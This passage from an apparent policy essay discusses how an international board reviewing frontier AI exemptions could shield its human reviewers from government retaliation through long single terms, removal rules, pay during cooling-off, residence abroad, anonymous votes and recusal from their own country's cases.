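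Some candidates will therefore be much easier to threaten than others. Appointing only people from countries with independent courts would avoid the problem, but it would exclude most Chinese engineers with frontier experience and give China good reason to reject the board's findings. It would be better to tell candidates plainly about the risk and let members withdraw from a case confidentially, without explaining why.

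A government can most easily punish a reviewer by damaging their career, because it can do so without any legal process. Many security specialists need a clearance for their next job, and American courts rarely question a decision to revoke one. A reviewer may never learn whether a lost clearance or a rejected grant application was a punishment. The board can't prevent such retaliation, but it can make reviewers less dependent on their own governments.

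### Terms, pay and secret votes

| Protection | Pressure it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One long term, with no second | Threats to block reappointment | Threats about the next job |
| Removal only for proven misconduct or incapacity | Dismissal over a vote | False accusations of misconduct |
| International pay and pension | Control through salary | Property and relatives' incomes at home |
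| Residence abroad | Arrest, exit bans and visits from officials | Relatives at home, and pressure from the host state |
| Anonymous votes | Punishment of individual members | Leaks, and unanimous decisions |
| No nationals on their own country's cases | The strongest reason to apply pressure | Requests from allies and rivals |

ICC judges serve nine years and can't be re-elected. A four-year term would suit a board short of reviewers, but it gives them less security because they would soon need another job. It is also too short for a normal UN pension, which requires five years of contributions. The board could compensate by paying former reviewers half their old salary during the cooling-off period, when they can't work in industry. They would then be under less pressure to accept a post from their own government. For a board of 40 on $500,000 each, with 20 former reviewers in the cooling-off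 period at any time, this would cost $5 million a year, a quarter of the salary bill.

Courts protect their members much better than the MIRI draft protects its Director-General, whom the Executive Council can recall without stated grounds. The International Court of Justice can dismiss a judge only if all the other judges agree. On a seven-member board, that rule would let one ally save a corrupt reviewer. At the International Criminal Court, two-thirds of the other judges must recommend removal, and then two-thirds of the member states must vote for it. On a board of seven, four of the other six members would have to agree before governments could vote. This seems the better model, because neither a hostile group of states nor a clique on the board could remove a reviewer on its own.

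Living abroad would have solved Mazilu's most immediate problem, since Romania could not have refused him an exit permit if he had already left. But it gives the host country more influence over reviewers, as the loyalty investigations in New York showed. The board should sit in a state with no frontier developer, and that state should agree in advance to let former reviewers stay if returning home would be dangerous. Reviewers will also need travel documents that their own governments can't cancel. The UN issues its travel document, the laissez-passer, only to officials. It gives experts a certificate that speeds up visas but doesn't replace a passport.

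Anonymous voting would make it harder for governments to single out reviewers for sanctions. The United States justified several of its sanctions on ICC judges by citing particular rulings that those judges had signed. The EU's Court of Justice publishes no votes or dissents. An exemption board could publish only the vote count and have its ethics officer keep the signed reasons in a separate file. Members should not keep copies, because a government could force them to use those copies to prove how they voted. A unanimous count would reveal every member's vote, but a government would then have to punish seven people from several countries, which is much harder to do quietly. Secrecy also protects a bribed member, so the ethics officer and any later investigator must be able to see how each member voted.

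Keeping reviewers off their own country's cases would avoid the situation that got both Mazilu and Cumaraswamy into trouble. A Malaysian judge questioned whether the UN should have asked a Malaysian to investigate Malaysia's courts. Annan replied that Cumaraswamy had a right and a duty to investigate them. That was a sound defence for a human rights investigator with a worldwide mandate, but an exemption board can usually send the case to another specialist.
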